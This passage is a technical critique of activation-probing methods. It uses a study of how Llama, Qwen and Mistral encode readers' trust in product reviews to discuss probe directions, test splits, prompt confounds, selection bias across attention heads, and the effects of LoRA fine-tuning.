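where A has one row per text, Y holds the ratings and I is the identity matrix. Gurnee and Tegmark used this method to predict latitude, longitude and dates. It could also predict the average of two readers' trustworthiness ratings directly, without a cut-off that treats a 3 and a 5 as the same.

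The third method needs no optimisation. It takes the mean activation of each class and subtracts:

v = μ₊ − μ₋

The score of a new text is v·h. With contrast pairs, the subtraction also cancels whatever the two members of a pair share.

Logistic regression and the difference of means can give very different directions. Suppose an activation has two entries, and within each class both entries have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8 with each other. High-trust reviews average 1 higher than low-trust ones on the first entry and 0.5 higher on the second, so the difference of means points along (2, 1).

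For bell-curve classes that share a covariance matrix Σ, *The sign of the logistic regression coefficient* (2014) gives the logistic weights, with unlimited data and no penalty, as w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋). Here Σ has 1 on the diagonal and 0.8 elsewhere. Its inverse has 1/0.36 on the diagonal and −0.8/0.36 elsewhere, so

w = (1 − 0.8 × 0.5, −0.8 × 1 + 0.5) / 0.36 = (1.67, −0.83)

The logistic probe points along (2, −1), 53° from the difference of means. It gives the second entry a negative weight even though that entry is higher in high-trust reviews. Most of the variation in the second entry is shared with the first and is unrelated to trust, so subtracting the second entry removes noise from the first. With classes of equal size and the best cut-off, the logistic probe labels 71% of reviews correctly and the difference of means 67%.

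The logistic direction is therefore the better predictor in this case, but its weights don't describe how high-trust and low-trust reviews differ on average. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) found that the two methods were about equally accurate at telling true statements from false ones, but that intervening along the difference of means had more effect on a model's output. As the penalty λ grows, the logistic direction turns towards the difference of means, so two researchers who use different penalties on the same data can get different directions.

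In PoolBench, replacing the difference of means with another way of constructing the direction changed the AUC by about 0.15, roughly nine times the gap between the best pooling rule and the last token. Hazenoot and colleagues compared a linear probe with the recursive feature machine, which fits a nonlinear predictor to the activations and takes the directions that most affect its output as concept vectors. Given the same training and test sentences, the linear probe was more accurate than the leading concept vector in all 12 combinations of model and topic, by 4.3 percentage points on average, although they had expected the recursive feature machine to do best. The difference was statistically significant in five combinations. Part of the difference may come from how they combined layers, because the linear method learned a weight for each layer, while the concept-vector score was a plain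 average across layers.

### Testing on new texts

A random split can put related texts in both the training and test sets. PEACE-Reviews contains two texts by each writer, so in a random 80/20 split, about 80% of the test reviews would have the same writer's other review in the training set. If readers tend to find some writers more credible than others, a probe could gain accuracy by learning individual writing styles. Yeo and colleagues don't mention keeping each writer's texts in the same set.

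Kavuri, Elenjical and Varma (2026), in *Anticipating Errors Before Generation*, took the precaution of testing only on topics absent from the training set when they probed for the misconceptions behind wrong answers to maths questions. Gurnee and Tegmark found that a similar split, holding out entire countries, raised their error measure for Llama 2 7B from 0.071 to 0.170, where random guessing would give 0.5.

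The test set has only 280 reviews, so an accuracy of about 66% has a margin of error of 5.5 percentage points.

### Linear and nonlinear probes

A nonlinear probe passes the activation through a small neural network, so it can detect patterns that no single direction captures. Yeo and colleagues trained three-layer networks with 64 units in each hidden layer. The best accuracies were:

| Model | Linear | Nonlinear | Difference in points |
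|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.5% | 64.8% | −1.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 61.8% | 65.5% | +3.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 66.9% | 67.6% | +0.7 |

On 280 reviews, these differences amount to about five fewer correct labels for Llama, ten more for Qwen and two more for Mistral. F1 moved in the opposite direction for two of the models, rising from 66.4 to 69.0 for Llama and falling from 68.8 to 67.8 for Qwen. Differences this small and inconsistent could easily depend on which reviews were in the test set.

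If a more flexible probe does no better than a linear one, that is some evidence that the linear probe already captures most of the signal either can find. It doesn't rule out a nonlinear representation of trust, because a flexible probe needs more data to find one. On Kavuri and colleagues' first dataset, which had 565 examples, the linear probe did at least as well as the nonlinear one in 11 of 12 comparisons. On a second dataset, with 15,384 examples, the nonlinear probe did better in all 12, but by an average of only 0.022 in macro F1. The datasets differ in other ways, and the larger one has only 3,846 distinct questions. Still, a set of 1,120 reviews with noisy labels is closer to the first dataset. Agarwal found that nonlinear probes scored up to 0.18 lower in AUC on some difficult concepts because they overfitted the training data.

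A large gain would also be hard to interpret. As *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) points out, a sufficiently powerful probe can succeed through its own capacity and not because of any structure in the representation. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) corrects for this with a control task in which each word form has a random label. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real labels minus the accuracy on the random ones, and the corrected gain is

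gap = selectivity(nonlinear) − selectivity(linear)

Suppose a nonlinear probe scores 70% on real labels and 60% on random ones, while a linear probe scores 67% and 52%. Subtracting the random-label score leaves 10 points for the nonlinear probe and 15 for the linear one, so the nonlinear probe's 3-point advantage on real labels is probably due to memorisation. This correction is harder to apply to reviews because a review, unlike a word, doesn't recur in the test set. The random labels would have to be attached to something that does recur, such as the type of product.

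In their appendix, Yeo and colleagues say that nonlinear probes gave "only small gains" and conclude that the signal is largely linear. In their conclusion, however, they say that trustworthiness "also benefits from nonlinear decoding" and that some aspects of it lie in complex representational structures. The figures support the appendix better, although even "small gains" is wrong for Llama's accuracy. Because the probes mislabel a third of the reviews, they cannot show that trust is strictly linearly separable.

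### A prompt that asks for the label

In the system prompt, Yeo and colleagues told the model that it was an evaluator trained to assess perceived trustworthiness. The user's message contained the review and an instruction to reply with one word, "high" or "low", and it ended with "Answer:". They recorded the activations at the final token, just before the model produces that word. The labels are also "high" and "low", so a probe could succeed by detecting the answer the model is about to give.

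They conclude that models acquire trust signals "without explicit supervision". This is true in the sense that nobody had fine-tuned the models on trust labels before fitting the first set of probes. But it does not follow that a model registers how trustworthy a review seems when it reads the review for another purpose, such as writing a summary.

Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, showed how strongly activations can reflect the word a model is about to write. They had models reason in writing about puzzles with several candidate answers, and recorded activations just before the model named a wrong candidate. From the same activations, they trained one probe to predict the candidate about to be named and another to predict the model's final answer. In Qwen 3.5 4B, the first probe was right 96.6% of the time, compared with about 23% for guessing, and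 the second was right 22.1% of the time, compared with about 19% for guessing. The final answer became easy to decode only just before the model wrote it, with accuracy rising from 18% sixteen tokens before to 39% four tokens before and 86% one token before.

Han and colleagues found an exception to this pattern. Using a different model, task and type of probe, they could decode the final answer better than the next candidate. They could tell the two apart because the upcoming word differed from the final answer. In the trust prompt, the upcoming word is the model's verdict, so a single probe at that token cannot separate the two.

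The probe may still detect information that the model's answers don't reflect. Llama's answers appear to have been right about 57% of the time, well below the accuracy of its best probe. But a model that ranks reviews well can still answer "low" too often, and a probe trained on human labels would correct that bias. It would be fairer to compare the probe's AUC with the AUC of the model's probability of answering "high", because AUC doesn't depend on the cut-off. Hazenoot and colleagues made this comparison for ESG content, and the probe's AUC was higher in all 12 cases, by 0.046 on average.

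There is also good evidence that models encode some properties without being asked about them. Gurnee and Tegmark found that asking for a place's coordinates made little or no difference to how well they could decode those coordinates. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that a representation of confidence forms while the model is answering, before anything indicates that it will have to rate its confidence. For emotion, *Decoding Emotion in the Deep* (Zhang and Zhong, 2025) reports 70% to 77% accuracy over seven categories from the raw text alone, and adding the chat template raised this by one to five points. However, the labels came from another language model, and such labels may be easier to predict than human ones.

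Hazenoot and colleagues' tests on governance content come closest to the comparison that the trust study lacks. Last-token probes reached 83% accuracy in all three models when the prompt was the bare sentence, and 86% to 88% when the same sentences were placed in the best of six prompts that asked about governance. Labeling every sentence irrelevant would be about 73% accurate, so most of the signal was present without the question. With mean pooling, accuracy varied by at most 2.4 points across all seven prompts. These results may not carry over to trust, because governance is a topic with its own vocabulary. Predicting the next word requires keeping track of topics, but it less obviously requires judging whether a reviewer is sincere.

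The question in a prompt can also change what a direction represents. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) used separate prompts for answering a question and for stating confidence. Under the answering prompt, a ridge probe's scores correlated .80 with how often the model got each question right, although the prompt never mentioned confidence. The direction for stated confidence was almost at right angles to that probe's direction. When a single prompt asked for both an answer and a confidence rating, the directions for confidence and accuracy were largely opposed, with a cosine similarity as low as −0.63. A direction found under a prompt that requests a trust rating may therefore differ from what the model computes when it only reads a review.

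To separate the two, researchers could run the same 1,400 reviews under a neutral prompt, with the same split, sites and fitting method. To keep the answer format the same, the neutral prompt should ask another question with a one-word answer, such as whether the review concerns a product or a service. The system prompt also has to change, because it mentions trustworthiness before the review and can affect every token that follows. Recording at the end of the review instead of after "Answer:" would not remove that influence.

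Each prompt also needs its own probe. *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026) found that a probe trained under one prompt scored 0.77 to 0.83 on a version of F1 under that prompt, but 0.16 to 0.73 when the researchers adapted the prompt. Padding of the same length also reduced the scores, so a probe's failure to transfer doesn't prove that the information is gone.

If new probes did equally well under the neutral prompt, that would directly support the claim that models encode perceived trustworthiness without being asked. If their performance fell to chance, the signal would probably have come from the question. A third condition could keep the trust question but ask for "A" or "B", with the letters' meanings swapped for a random half of the reviews. A probe that still predicted the readers' ratings could not be relying only on the upcoming word, but it might be detecting a judgement the model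 made only because the prompt asked for one.

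## Layer and attention-head maps

Researchers can record activations from every attention head, plot the results on a grid of layers and heads, and look for where the signal for trustworthiness is strongest. Yeo and colleagues made two grids for each of their three models. One compares the size of each head's activations for high-trust and low-trust reviews. The other shows the accuracy of a linear probe on each head.

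### Differences in activation size

The first map needs no probe. For head h in layer ℓ, let A be the head's output at the last token, a vector of 128 numbers, and let ‖A‖₁ be the sum of their absolute values. The map plots

Δ(ℓ, h) = average ‖A‖₁ over high-trust reviews − average ‖A‖₁ over low-trust reviews

A positive value means the head's activations are larger, on average, for reviews that readers found trustworthy. The largest differences were in the final layers of Qwen, in the middle to late layers of Mistral, and at all depths in Llama. Yeo and colleagues conclude that all three models distinguish high-trust from low-trust texts, but at different depths.

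Two groups of activations can differ in direction without differing in size. Suppose a head outputs (3, 1) for every high-trust review and (1, 3) for every low-trust one. Both vectors have a size of 4, so Δ is zero and the map is blank at that head. But a probe with w = (1, −1) scores every high-trust review 2 and every low-trust review −2, which separates them perfectly.

A head can also stand out on the map when no linear probe can separate the groups. If the high-trust activations are (2, 2) and (−2, −2) and the low-trust ones are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), the sizes are 4 and 2, but no linear probe can separate the groups because the low-trust points lie between the high-trust ones on a single line. The two maps measure different things, so they can disagree even if both are free of error.

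A difference in the size of a head's output may also have little to do with trust. The output is a weighted average of vectors from many tokens, and the average tends to be small when the vectors point in different directions. If reviews in one class were longer, that alone might cause a size difference in many heads.

The map's colours are hard to interpret too. Yeo and colleagues divided each model's differences by the largest absolute difference in that model, so every map reaches 1 or −1 somewhere, however small the differences are. Even a map made from randomly shuffled labels would do so. Testing each head separately at the usual 5% level wouldn't solve this, because about 51 of 1,024 uninformative heads would appear significant by chance.

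*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a famous case of this error. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis tested many brain locations without correcting for their number, and so found regions that predicted the emotions in the photographs. The paper repeats the exercise with a version of BERT with random weights. Across 300 sentences from film reviews, some of its activation patterns correlated "significantly" with whether the sentence was favourable.

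### The best of a thousand heads

The second map has the same problem in a form that is easier to calculate. Yeo and colleagues tested one probe per head and reported the head with the highest test accuracy in each model. If a probe only guesses between two equally common labels, its accuracy on 280 reviews has a standard error of

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 280) = 0.030

or 3 percentage points. A single guessing probe would rarely reach 60%, but the best of many might. On average, the largest of 1,024 independent draws from a bell curve lies about 3.25 standard errors above the mean, which gives 50 + 3.25 × 2.99 = 59.7%. Qwen has 28 layers with 28 heads each, or 784 heads, and the figure is almost the same.

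| Model | Heads | Best head | Its accuracy | Expected best if all heads guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,024 | layer 24, head 28 | 66.5% | 59.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 784 | layer 25, head 15 | 61.8% | 59.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 1,024 | layer 32, head 9 | 66.9% | 59.7% |

The peaks for Llama and Mistral are about 7 points above what luck would produce. Under these assumptions, a guessing head would do so well less than once in 10,000 tries. Qwen's peak is only 2.3 points above what luck would produce, and the best of 784 guessing heads would match or beat it about 4% of the time.

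But about 55% of the test reviews appear to be in the high class, so an uninformative probe can gain a little accuracy by answering "high" more often. If it answered "high" for three quarters of the reviews, regardless of their content, it would be right 52.5% of the time. The best of 784 such probes would be expected to score 60.7%, and the chance of reaching Qwen's peak would rise to about 16%. The expected best does not rise by the full 5 points, because probes that always answer "high" all score exactly 55%, with no chance variation.

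Heads are not independent either. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HalluTracer*, fitted a probe to every head to predict whether statements were true. Within a layer, the probabilities from different heads had an average correlation of 0.75 in Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.74 in Llama 3.1 8B. Heads that make the same mistakes give luck fewer chances. If the test errors of every pair of heads had a correlation of r, the expected best of 1,024 would be about

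50 + 9.7 × √(1 − r)

which is 57% for r = 0.5. However, the luck that remains is shared, so an easy test set would lift the whole map at once. The best score would vary by about 2 points from one test set to another, compared with 1 point for independent heads.

Qwen's peak is therefore more convincing because of correlation but less convincing because of unequal classes, and determining which effect is larger would require the activations. The evidence that at least one head carries information about the label is strong for Llama and Mistral and borderline for Qwen.

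Selecting the best head also exaggerates real signals. If all 1,024 of Llama's heads had a true accuracy of 57% and their errors were independent, the best would be expected to score 66.6% on 280 reviews, almost exactly the reported peak of 66.5%. Correlations between heads make this extreme case unlikely, but it shows that a peak this high can rule out pure guessing without showing that layer 24, head 28 is better than its neighbours. On new reviews, that head would probably score lower, and a different head might come first.

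### Choosing a head fairly

The simplest remedy is to choose the head on one set of reviews and score it on another. Yeo and colleagues could have set aside 280 of their 1,120 training reviews, picked the head that did best on them, and tested only that head on the final 280. The test score would then be an unbiased estimate for the chosen head, though fewer reviews would be left for training. *Counting on Thinking* (2026) also uses separate conversations to select and evaluate heads, which it chooses by how strongly they attend to certain letters.

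The result from a single split of the data can be due to luck, so it helps to repeat the procedure with many random splits, which gives an average score and shows how often each location scores highest. Guo and colleagues chose the best layer on each of five training folds. For one collection of statements, the best layer for Llama 3.1 8B was the same every time, but for Qwen 2.5 7B it was different on every fold. A researcher who had used only one fold might have reported any of those five layers as the place where Qwen represents truth.

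The third remedy tests whether the best score could be due to chance. The researcher shuffles the trust labels, refits all the probes and records the best accuracy anywhere on the map. After B such shuffles, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of shuffles whose best accuracy matches or beats the real one) / (B + 1)

as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* sets out. With 100 shuffles, the smallest possible value is 1/101, or just under 0.01. The shuffled maps keep the same heads and the same class sizes, so the test allows for correlation and imbalance without any assumptions about either. It is also cheap, because the activations stay the same and only the small probes need refitting.

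*Readable, Faithful, Used* (Robbani, 2026) applied all three remedies to a base version of Mistral 7B to test whether the model's activations for demographic groups, such as young Democrats, are arranged like the groups' real survey answers. For each head, Robbani computed a rank correlation between the distances separating groups in the survey and those in the activations. Robbani then shuffled the groups to find how high the best correlation among the 1,024 heads had to be for significance at the 5% level. The threshold was 0.34 to 0.46, depending on the type of group, and the best head in the unshuffled data exceeded it for all six types.

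But the correlations were smaller on data not used to select the heads. For groups defined by age and party, the best head's correlation fell from 0.74 to between 0.59 and 0.63. For race and religion, it fell from 0.45 to between 0.21 and 0.32. The top-ranked head also varied. For religion and party, head 16 in layer 11 ranked first in only 87 of 200 random splits, though that is a strong result among so many candidates. Robbani calls the choice of head for race and religion "a lottery".

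Because these are correlations rather than accuracies, the amount of shrinkage doesn't carry over to the trust probes. But the model has the same number of heads, and the example shows that correction can change a signal's reported strength and location without eliminating the signal.

### Where the trust maps disagree

Yeo and colleagues repeated both analyses on the residual stream, which gives four maps for each model:

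| Model | Size difference, heads | Probe accuracy, heads | Size difference, residual stream | Probe accuracy, residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama (32 layers) | early to late | broad, best at layer 24 | rises in the middle, collapses at the end | best around layers 18 to 24 |
| Qwen (28 layers) | final layers | very early and later layers, best at 25 | weak, with erratic swings near the end | best around layers 18 to 24 |
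| Mistral (32 layers) | middle to late | rises with depth, best at layer 32 | rises steadily to the end | best around layers 18 to 24 |

The paper describes the patterns in the probe maps as consistent with those in the size maps. This is roughly true of Llama, where both head maps are spread over many layers and the best head is within the range where the residual stream peaks. The claim is harder to accept for the other two models.

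In Qwen, the size differences are in the final layers, but the probe map also has strong heads in very early ones. The best nonlinear probe was in layer 2, and the best linear probe was in layer 25. The residual stream shows almost no size difference in the early layers, which Yeo and colleagues take as evidence that trust does not form at the level of individual words. If they are right, the most likely explanation for the strong early heads is that many of Qwen's heads have similar accuracy and chance determines which ranks first, since Qwen's best linear score is close to what chance could produce.

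In Mistral, linear probes work best on a head in the last layer, nonlinear probes work best on a head in layer 10, and the residual stream is most decodable between those layers. A head in the last layer may mostly carry the answer the model is about to give, because only that layer's feed-forward unit and the final conversion to word probabilities come after it.

The disagreement affects the study's main conclusion about depth. Yeo and colleagues conclude from the head maps that the models allocate trust signals "differently across representational depth", but from the residual stream that the middle layers are "a shared location for trust-related processing". Both statements can be true only if the heads and the residual stream reveal different things, in which case neither map alone shows where a model represents trust. The shared range also falls at different relative depths, since layer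 24 is three quarters of the way through Llama and Mistral but six sevenths of the way through Qwen.

The residual stream grows as layers add to it, which further complicates its size map. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes this growth as exponential, and *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) measured a factor of 4.4 across the layers it analysed in Qwen3-8B-Base, a later relative of the Qwen model in the trust study. If high-trust reviews produced activations 1% larger at every layer of such a model, the absolute difference would also grow 4.4-fold, although nothing about trust had changed. This growth could explain part of Mistral's steady rise. Dividing each layer's difference by the average activation size at that layer would remove the effect.

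### Spread across many heads, or diluted in the sum

The residual stream did at least as well as the best head, even though selection favours the heads. Llama has 1,024 heads, but its residual-stream curve has only 32 points. Even if these points were independent, the best of 32 probes guessing at random would be expected to score about 56%, compared with nearly 60% for the best of 1,024.

One explanation is that each head carries a little of the information. Let d be the gap between the two classes' average probe scores, divided by the standard deviation within a class. If the scores follow bell curves, then

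AUC = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. A head with d = 0.3 has an AUC of 0.58 and would hardly show on a map. Averaging the scores of k equally good heads, whose errors have a correlation of r, raises d to

d × √(k / (1 + (k − 1)r))

Combining 16 heads with independent errors raises d to 1.2 and the AUC to 0.80. A probe on the residual stream can use this combined signal because each layer adds the outputs of all its heads to the stream. A head map can therefore be blank even when the layer as a whole carries a clear signal.

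The gain depends on the heads making different errors. With r = 0.75, the same 16 heads would reach an AUC of only 0.60. Guo and colleagues found correlations of about that size for truthfulness, and their results fit the formula. They selected one head in each layer and averaged the probe scores over all layers. Picking the heads at random gave an AUC at most 0.7 points lower (on a scale of 100) than picking the best ones. Replacing the heads with the full residual stream changed the AUC by at most half a point on two collections of statements and raised it by about 2 points on the third.

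Averaging over layers helped more, beating the best single layer by 0.6 to 5.2 points in all 18 pairings of a model with a collection of statements. A truthfulness probe that uses only one layer therefore loses information, and the same could be true of trust probes.

Adding up components can also hide a signal. Robbani found that the best head matched the survey better than the best layer of the residual stream in five of six types of group, after correcting both for selection. For religion and party, the correlation was 0.44 for the head and 0.17 for the layer. A few heads probably carry the pattern, and the many other components in the sum dilute it. To test whether heads do better simply because they have fewer entries, Robbani projected the residual stream onto random sets of 128 dimensions. These projections reached a correlation of only 0.18.

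This result doesn't contradict the one for trust, because irrelevant variation affects the two methods differently. Robbani compared distances between whole activation vectors, so variation along any dimension affects the outcome. A fitted probe can give irrelevant dimensions a weight near zero if there are enough training examples to identify them. With only 1,120 training reviews, a probe can't do this fully, so dilution may still lower the accuracy of the trust probes on the residual stream.

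### Reading a depth curve

A depth curve plots a probe's accuracy on the residual stream against the layer. It shows where the label becomes easy to predict from a weighted sum of the activations at one token position. That can happen before, after or without any computation that concerns trust, so the curve's peak is not necessarily the layer where the model computes how trustworthy a review is.

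Probe accuracy in early layers may come from the words themselves. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* tested this on film reviews by comparing probes on BERT with probes on 100 copies that had random weights. Probes on every layer of the trained model predicted whether a sentence was favourable far better than chance. The gap between the trained model and the random copies widened in later layers but was not statistically significant at any layer. A network with random weights still passes on information about which words are present, and a probe can learn which of them indicate a favourable sentence. A depth curve should therefore be compared with the accuracy at the same layer of a randomised network rather than with 50%.

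A rise in the middle layers may occur because information arrives from another token, where the model computed it in an earlier layer. Suppose a reviewer admits halfway through that she never used the product. At the end of that sentence, the model might compute at layer 8 that this undermines the review, and a head might copy the result to the review's last token at layer 18. A probe on the last token would show a jump at layer 18, ten layers after the relevant computation. Running the probe at every token of the review would help distinguish the computation from the copying.

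A plateau in probe accuracy after the peak shows that the information persists, but later layers may not be processing it. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so its contribution is the difference between the stream after it and the stream before it. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) measured these contributions in Llama 3.1 70B and found that their size relative to the stream drops sharply near the middle of the model and stays low in most later layers, except the last few. If accuracy falls near the end, the information may be gone, or later additions may have made it harder for a linear probe to detect.

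The shape of the curve also depends on the task. Tak and colleagues found that emotion became decodable mainly in the middle layers, where patching also had its strongest effects. Harada and Hamada (2026), in *Psychological Concept Neurons*, could decode which Big Five trait a questionnaire item measures after about a fifth of the layers. A short item, such as one about being talkative, may require little more than word meanings, while understanding a 190-token account of a purchase requires combining information from many sentences. Two constructs could therefore peak at different depths because the texts differ.

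The curve of probe accuracy across layers also doesn't show where the model uses the information. Huang and Chang (2025) tested this in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, using a 12-layer image model that they had trained to count objects. They copied activations from one image's run into another's, one layer at a time, and checked whether the count changed. They also fitted probes for the count at every layer. In the middle layers, copying the activations at object positions changed the answer, although probes could recover little about the count from them. In the final layers, probes at those positions were more than 90% accurate, but copying the activations had no effect. At the token from which the model reads its answer, probes could decode the count by the middle layers, but copying that token's activations changed the answer only in the last layers.

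The model and the task are far simpler than a language model judging reviews, but similar mismatches occur in larger models. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports a probe that was perfect at every layer of Chameleon-7B, a model that handles both text and images. A flat curve can't show which layers matter, and the paper warns against treating them as equivalent. Robbani replaced the outputs of all 32 heads in a layer of Mistral 7B, one layer at a time. This affected the model's answers most clearly for groups defined by race and political ideology, whose arrangement in the activations was among the least faithful to the survey. The types of group with the most faithful arrangement showed no effect that remained significant after correction.

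## What fine-tuning changes

Yeo and colleagues fine-tuned their three models on the trustworthiness ratings and repeated the layer and head analyses. They wanted to know whether this training restructures the trust signal or only sharpens it. "Restructure" can mean several things, so the question has to be split into four that researchers can measure separately:

1. **Location:** does the layer where a probe works best move?
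2. **Direction:** does the vector that separates high-trust from low-trust reviews rotate?
3. **Decodability:** does a probe fitted to the new activations predict the labels better than the old probe did on the old ones?
4. **Use:** do the model's own answers begin to reflect information that its activations already contained?

Fine-tuning can change one aspect of a representation without changing others. For example, a direction could rotate by 30° while the best layer and the probe's accuracy stay the same. Yeo and colleagues measured the best layer and probe accuracy, but not direction. Their results for the models' own answers give some evidence about whether the models use the representation.

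### Why a retrained probe cannot detect rotation

Yeo and colleagues fitted new probes to the activations recorded after fine-tuning. A new probe finds whichever direction best separates the labels in those activations, so its accuracy can't show whether fine-tuning changed that direction.

Suppose fine-tuning gave every activation a quarter turn, so that (x, y) became (−y, x). Review A from the invented example in the first section would move from (1.2, 0.4) to (−0.4, 1.2). The original probe, with w = (2, −1) and b = −0.5, gave it a score of 1.5. Turning w in the same way gives (1, 2), and the score is again

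1 × (−0.4) + 2 × 1.2 − 0.5 = 1.5

The same is true of the other five reviews. It holds for any rotation R in any number of dimensions, because rotating both the probe's weights w and the activations h leaves their dot product unchanged, so (Rw)·(Rh) = w·h. A retrained probe can therefore exactly match the original probe's accuracy after a rotation of any size.

The old probe gives all six rotated reviews a negative score, so it labels every one "low" and its accuracy falls from 67% to 50%. To detect rotation, researchers have to apply the old probe to the new activations or measure the angle between the old and new directions. A map of activation sizes would not show this quarter turn, because the turn leaves the sum of the absolute values unchanged.

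### What LoRA did to the trust signal

Yeo and colleagues used rank-8 LoRA on all the attention and feed-forward matrices. In Llama 3.1 8B, this adds about 21 million trainable parameters, or 0.26% of the model's weights. After fine-tuning, probes on the residual stream still worked best between about layers 18 and 24. The differences in activation size between high-trust and low-trust reviews grew slightly but followed the same pattern across layers.

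Probe accuracy rose a little after fine-tuning. Yeo and colleagues report the improvement "at selected layers" in the main text, but describe small, uniform gains across layers in the appendix. They show the gains as line plots and don't state their size, so it is hard to tell whether the gains exceed the noise from a test set of 280 reviews.

The models' own answers changed more:

| Model | Own answers before | Own answers after | Best linear probe on a head before | "High" answers before | "High" answers after |
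|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.8% | 66.9% | 66.5% | 38% | 50% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 56.1% | 63.3% | 61.8% | 26% | 43% |
| Mistral 7B | 64.8% | 66.2% | 66.9% | 53% | 55% |

The last two columns are estimates calculated from the published accuracy and F1 scores. About 55% of the reviews were in the high class.

In all three models, the fine-tuned answers scored within 1.5 points of a probe applied before fine-tuning. Mistral's answers started close to that level and barely improved. One would expect this pattern if fine-tuning taught the models to report a signal they already had.

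Before fine-tuning, Qwen answered "high" for only about a quarter of the reviews, so fine-tuning could raise its accuracy just by lowering its cut-off for that answer. If the models' underlying scores follow bell curves, the best possible cut-off would have raised Qwen's accuracy from 56% to about 62% and Llama's from 57% to about 60%. Correcting a bias towards "low" could therefore explain most of Qwen's gain. Llama also became better at telling the reviews apart, since a better cut-off could not explain most of its gain.

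The match with the probes is also weaker evidence than it looks. Yeo and colleagues chose the best heads by their test scores, which inflates those heads' accuracies. Noisy ratings may also cap any method at around 70%, in which case two different methods could both score in the mid-sixties. A better test would compare the two methods' predictions on individual reviews. If the fine-tuned model's answers reflect the signal that the old probe detected, the two should get the same reviews wrong more often than bad labels alone would explain. Yeo and colleagues don't report this comparison.

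Yeo and colleagues don't say whether they kept the probes' test reviews out of the LoRA training data. With 21 million trainable parameters and at most 1,400 reviews, a model could memorise some of the labels. Its activations for those reviews would then contain those labels, and a probe tested on them would score higher than it should. The small size of the probe gains suggests that any such leak was minor, but even a minor leak could account for them.

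Both the probe's training reviews and its test reviews should be kept out of LoRA training. If only the test reviews are held out, the probe learns from activations that separate the labels unusually well, unlike the activations it is tested on.

### Whether pretraining built the signal

Yeo and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning sharpens distinctions the models had already learned in pretraining. Two earlier papers make this plausible. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023), Jain, Kirk and colleagues trained small transformers to count the a's in a string and then fine-tuned them to count the b's. In some of the fine-tuning data, every string had exactly one more b than a, so a model could get the right answer by counting the a's and adding one.

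The models took this shortcut. Linear probes could still recover the number of a's, and after gentle fine-tuning, removing 5 to 15 neurons brought back much of the original counting ability. Jain and colleagues call the small addition a "wrapper" around the old capability. The old count became harder to decode mainly when they used a higher learning rate (a tenth of the pretraining rate instead of a hundredth) and the new letter had been rare in the pretraining data. Probes could also still detect plot twists in the activations of small models trained on children's stories and then fine-tuned not to write twists.

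Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, studied a larger model, Llama 7B, on the task of tracking which object was in which of seven boxes. They found 72 attention heads that alone matched the whole model's accuracy of 66%. Fine-tuning on arithmetic raised the whole model's accuracy to 82%. The same 72 heads reached 72% to 73% in the fine-tuned versions, so most of the original mechanism had survived. But the set of heads that carried out the task had grown to 175, including nearly all of the original ones.

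These findings support the general idea of refinement, but the trust study can't show that the signal came from pretraining, because the models that Yeo and colleagues call "base" were all instruction-tuned. Instruction tuning often relies on human preferences, and people may well prefer answers that sound credible, so a model could have learned at that stage what readers find trustworthy. This is plausible, because other researchers have found psychometric structure in instruction-tuned models that was absent from the base versions.

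Qian and colleagues probed snapshots taken during pretraining, which gives more direct evidence of what pretraining can produce. Probe accuracy on their five dimensions rose early in pretraining and then fluctuated, and it was highest in the middle layers. When they computed a truthfulness direction from a snapshot about halfway through pretraining and added it to the activations of the finished chat model, the share of truthful answers on a standard set of questions rose from 39% to 73%. A direction computed from the chat model itself raised it to 70%.

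The model therefore contained useful information about truthfulness well before any instruction tuning, in a form that the finished model could still use. But Qian and colleagues' labels concern properties such as whether a statement is true or toxic, and nobody has shown the same for a reader's judgement that a reviewer is sincere.

### Whether LoRA favours refinement

Another objection is that LoRA could hardly have restructured anything. Each matrix changes by a matrix of rank 8, so the added term can move the output in only eight directions. This does limit how much of the representation can change. It doesn't protect any particular direction, however. Suppose a unit vector v carries trustworthiness in the output h of some matrix. An update of rank 1 can transfer that information to another vector, v′:

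h′ = h + (v′ − v)(v·h)

This removes the component of h along v and adds the same amount along v′. Rank 8 is more than enough to do this for a single construct, so if LoRA leaves a direction unchanged, the more likely reason is that moving it would not improve the answers.

Prakash and colleagues' results suggest that the rank of the weight update need not matter much. One of their arithmetic models was fine-tuned with LoRA and the other with full fine-tuning, on the same data. Both reached 82% accuracy, and the original 72 heads accounted for almost the same share of it (89% and 88%). This is a single comparison on a task far from trust, but it gives no sign that LoRA preserved the old mechanism better.

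### How a probe survives rotation

In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on four true base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each, a test the trust study left out. The successors were the developer's instruction-tuned model and a distilled reasoning model, which DeepSeek had made by fine-tuning the base model on 800,000 examples produced with its stronger model, R1.

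The probes had to separate safe requests from unsafe ones in XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which both kinds use the same alarming words. For example, "How can I kill a Python process?" is safe and "How can I kill a person?" is unsafe. Tsatsos averaged the residual stream over the last eight tokens of each prompt. He tested each probe only on types of prompt left out of its training, and he chose the layer without using the test prompts. To measure rotation, he computed the difference between the average unsafe and average safe activations in each model, then took the angle between the two models' differences.

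| Base model | AUC on the base model | Change after distillation | Rotation | Change after instruction tuning | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
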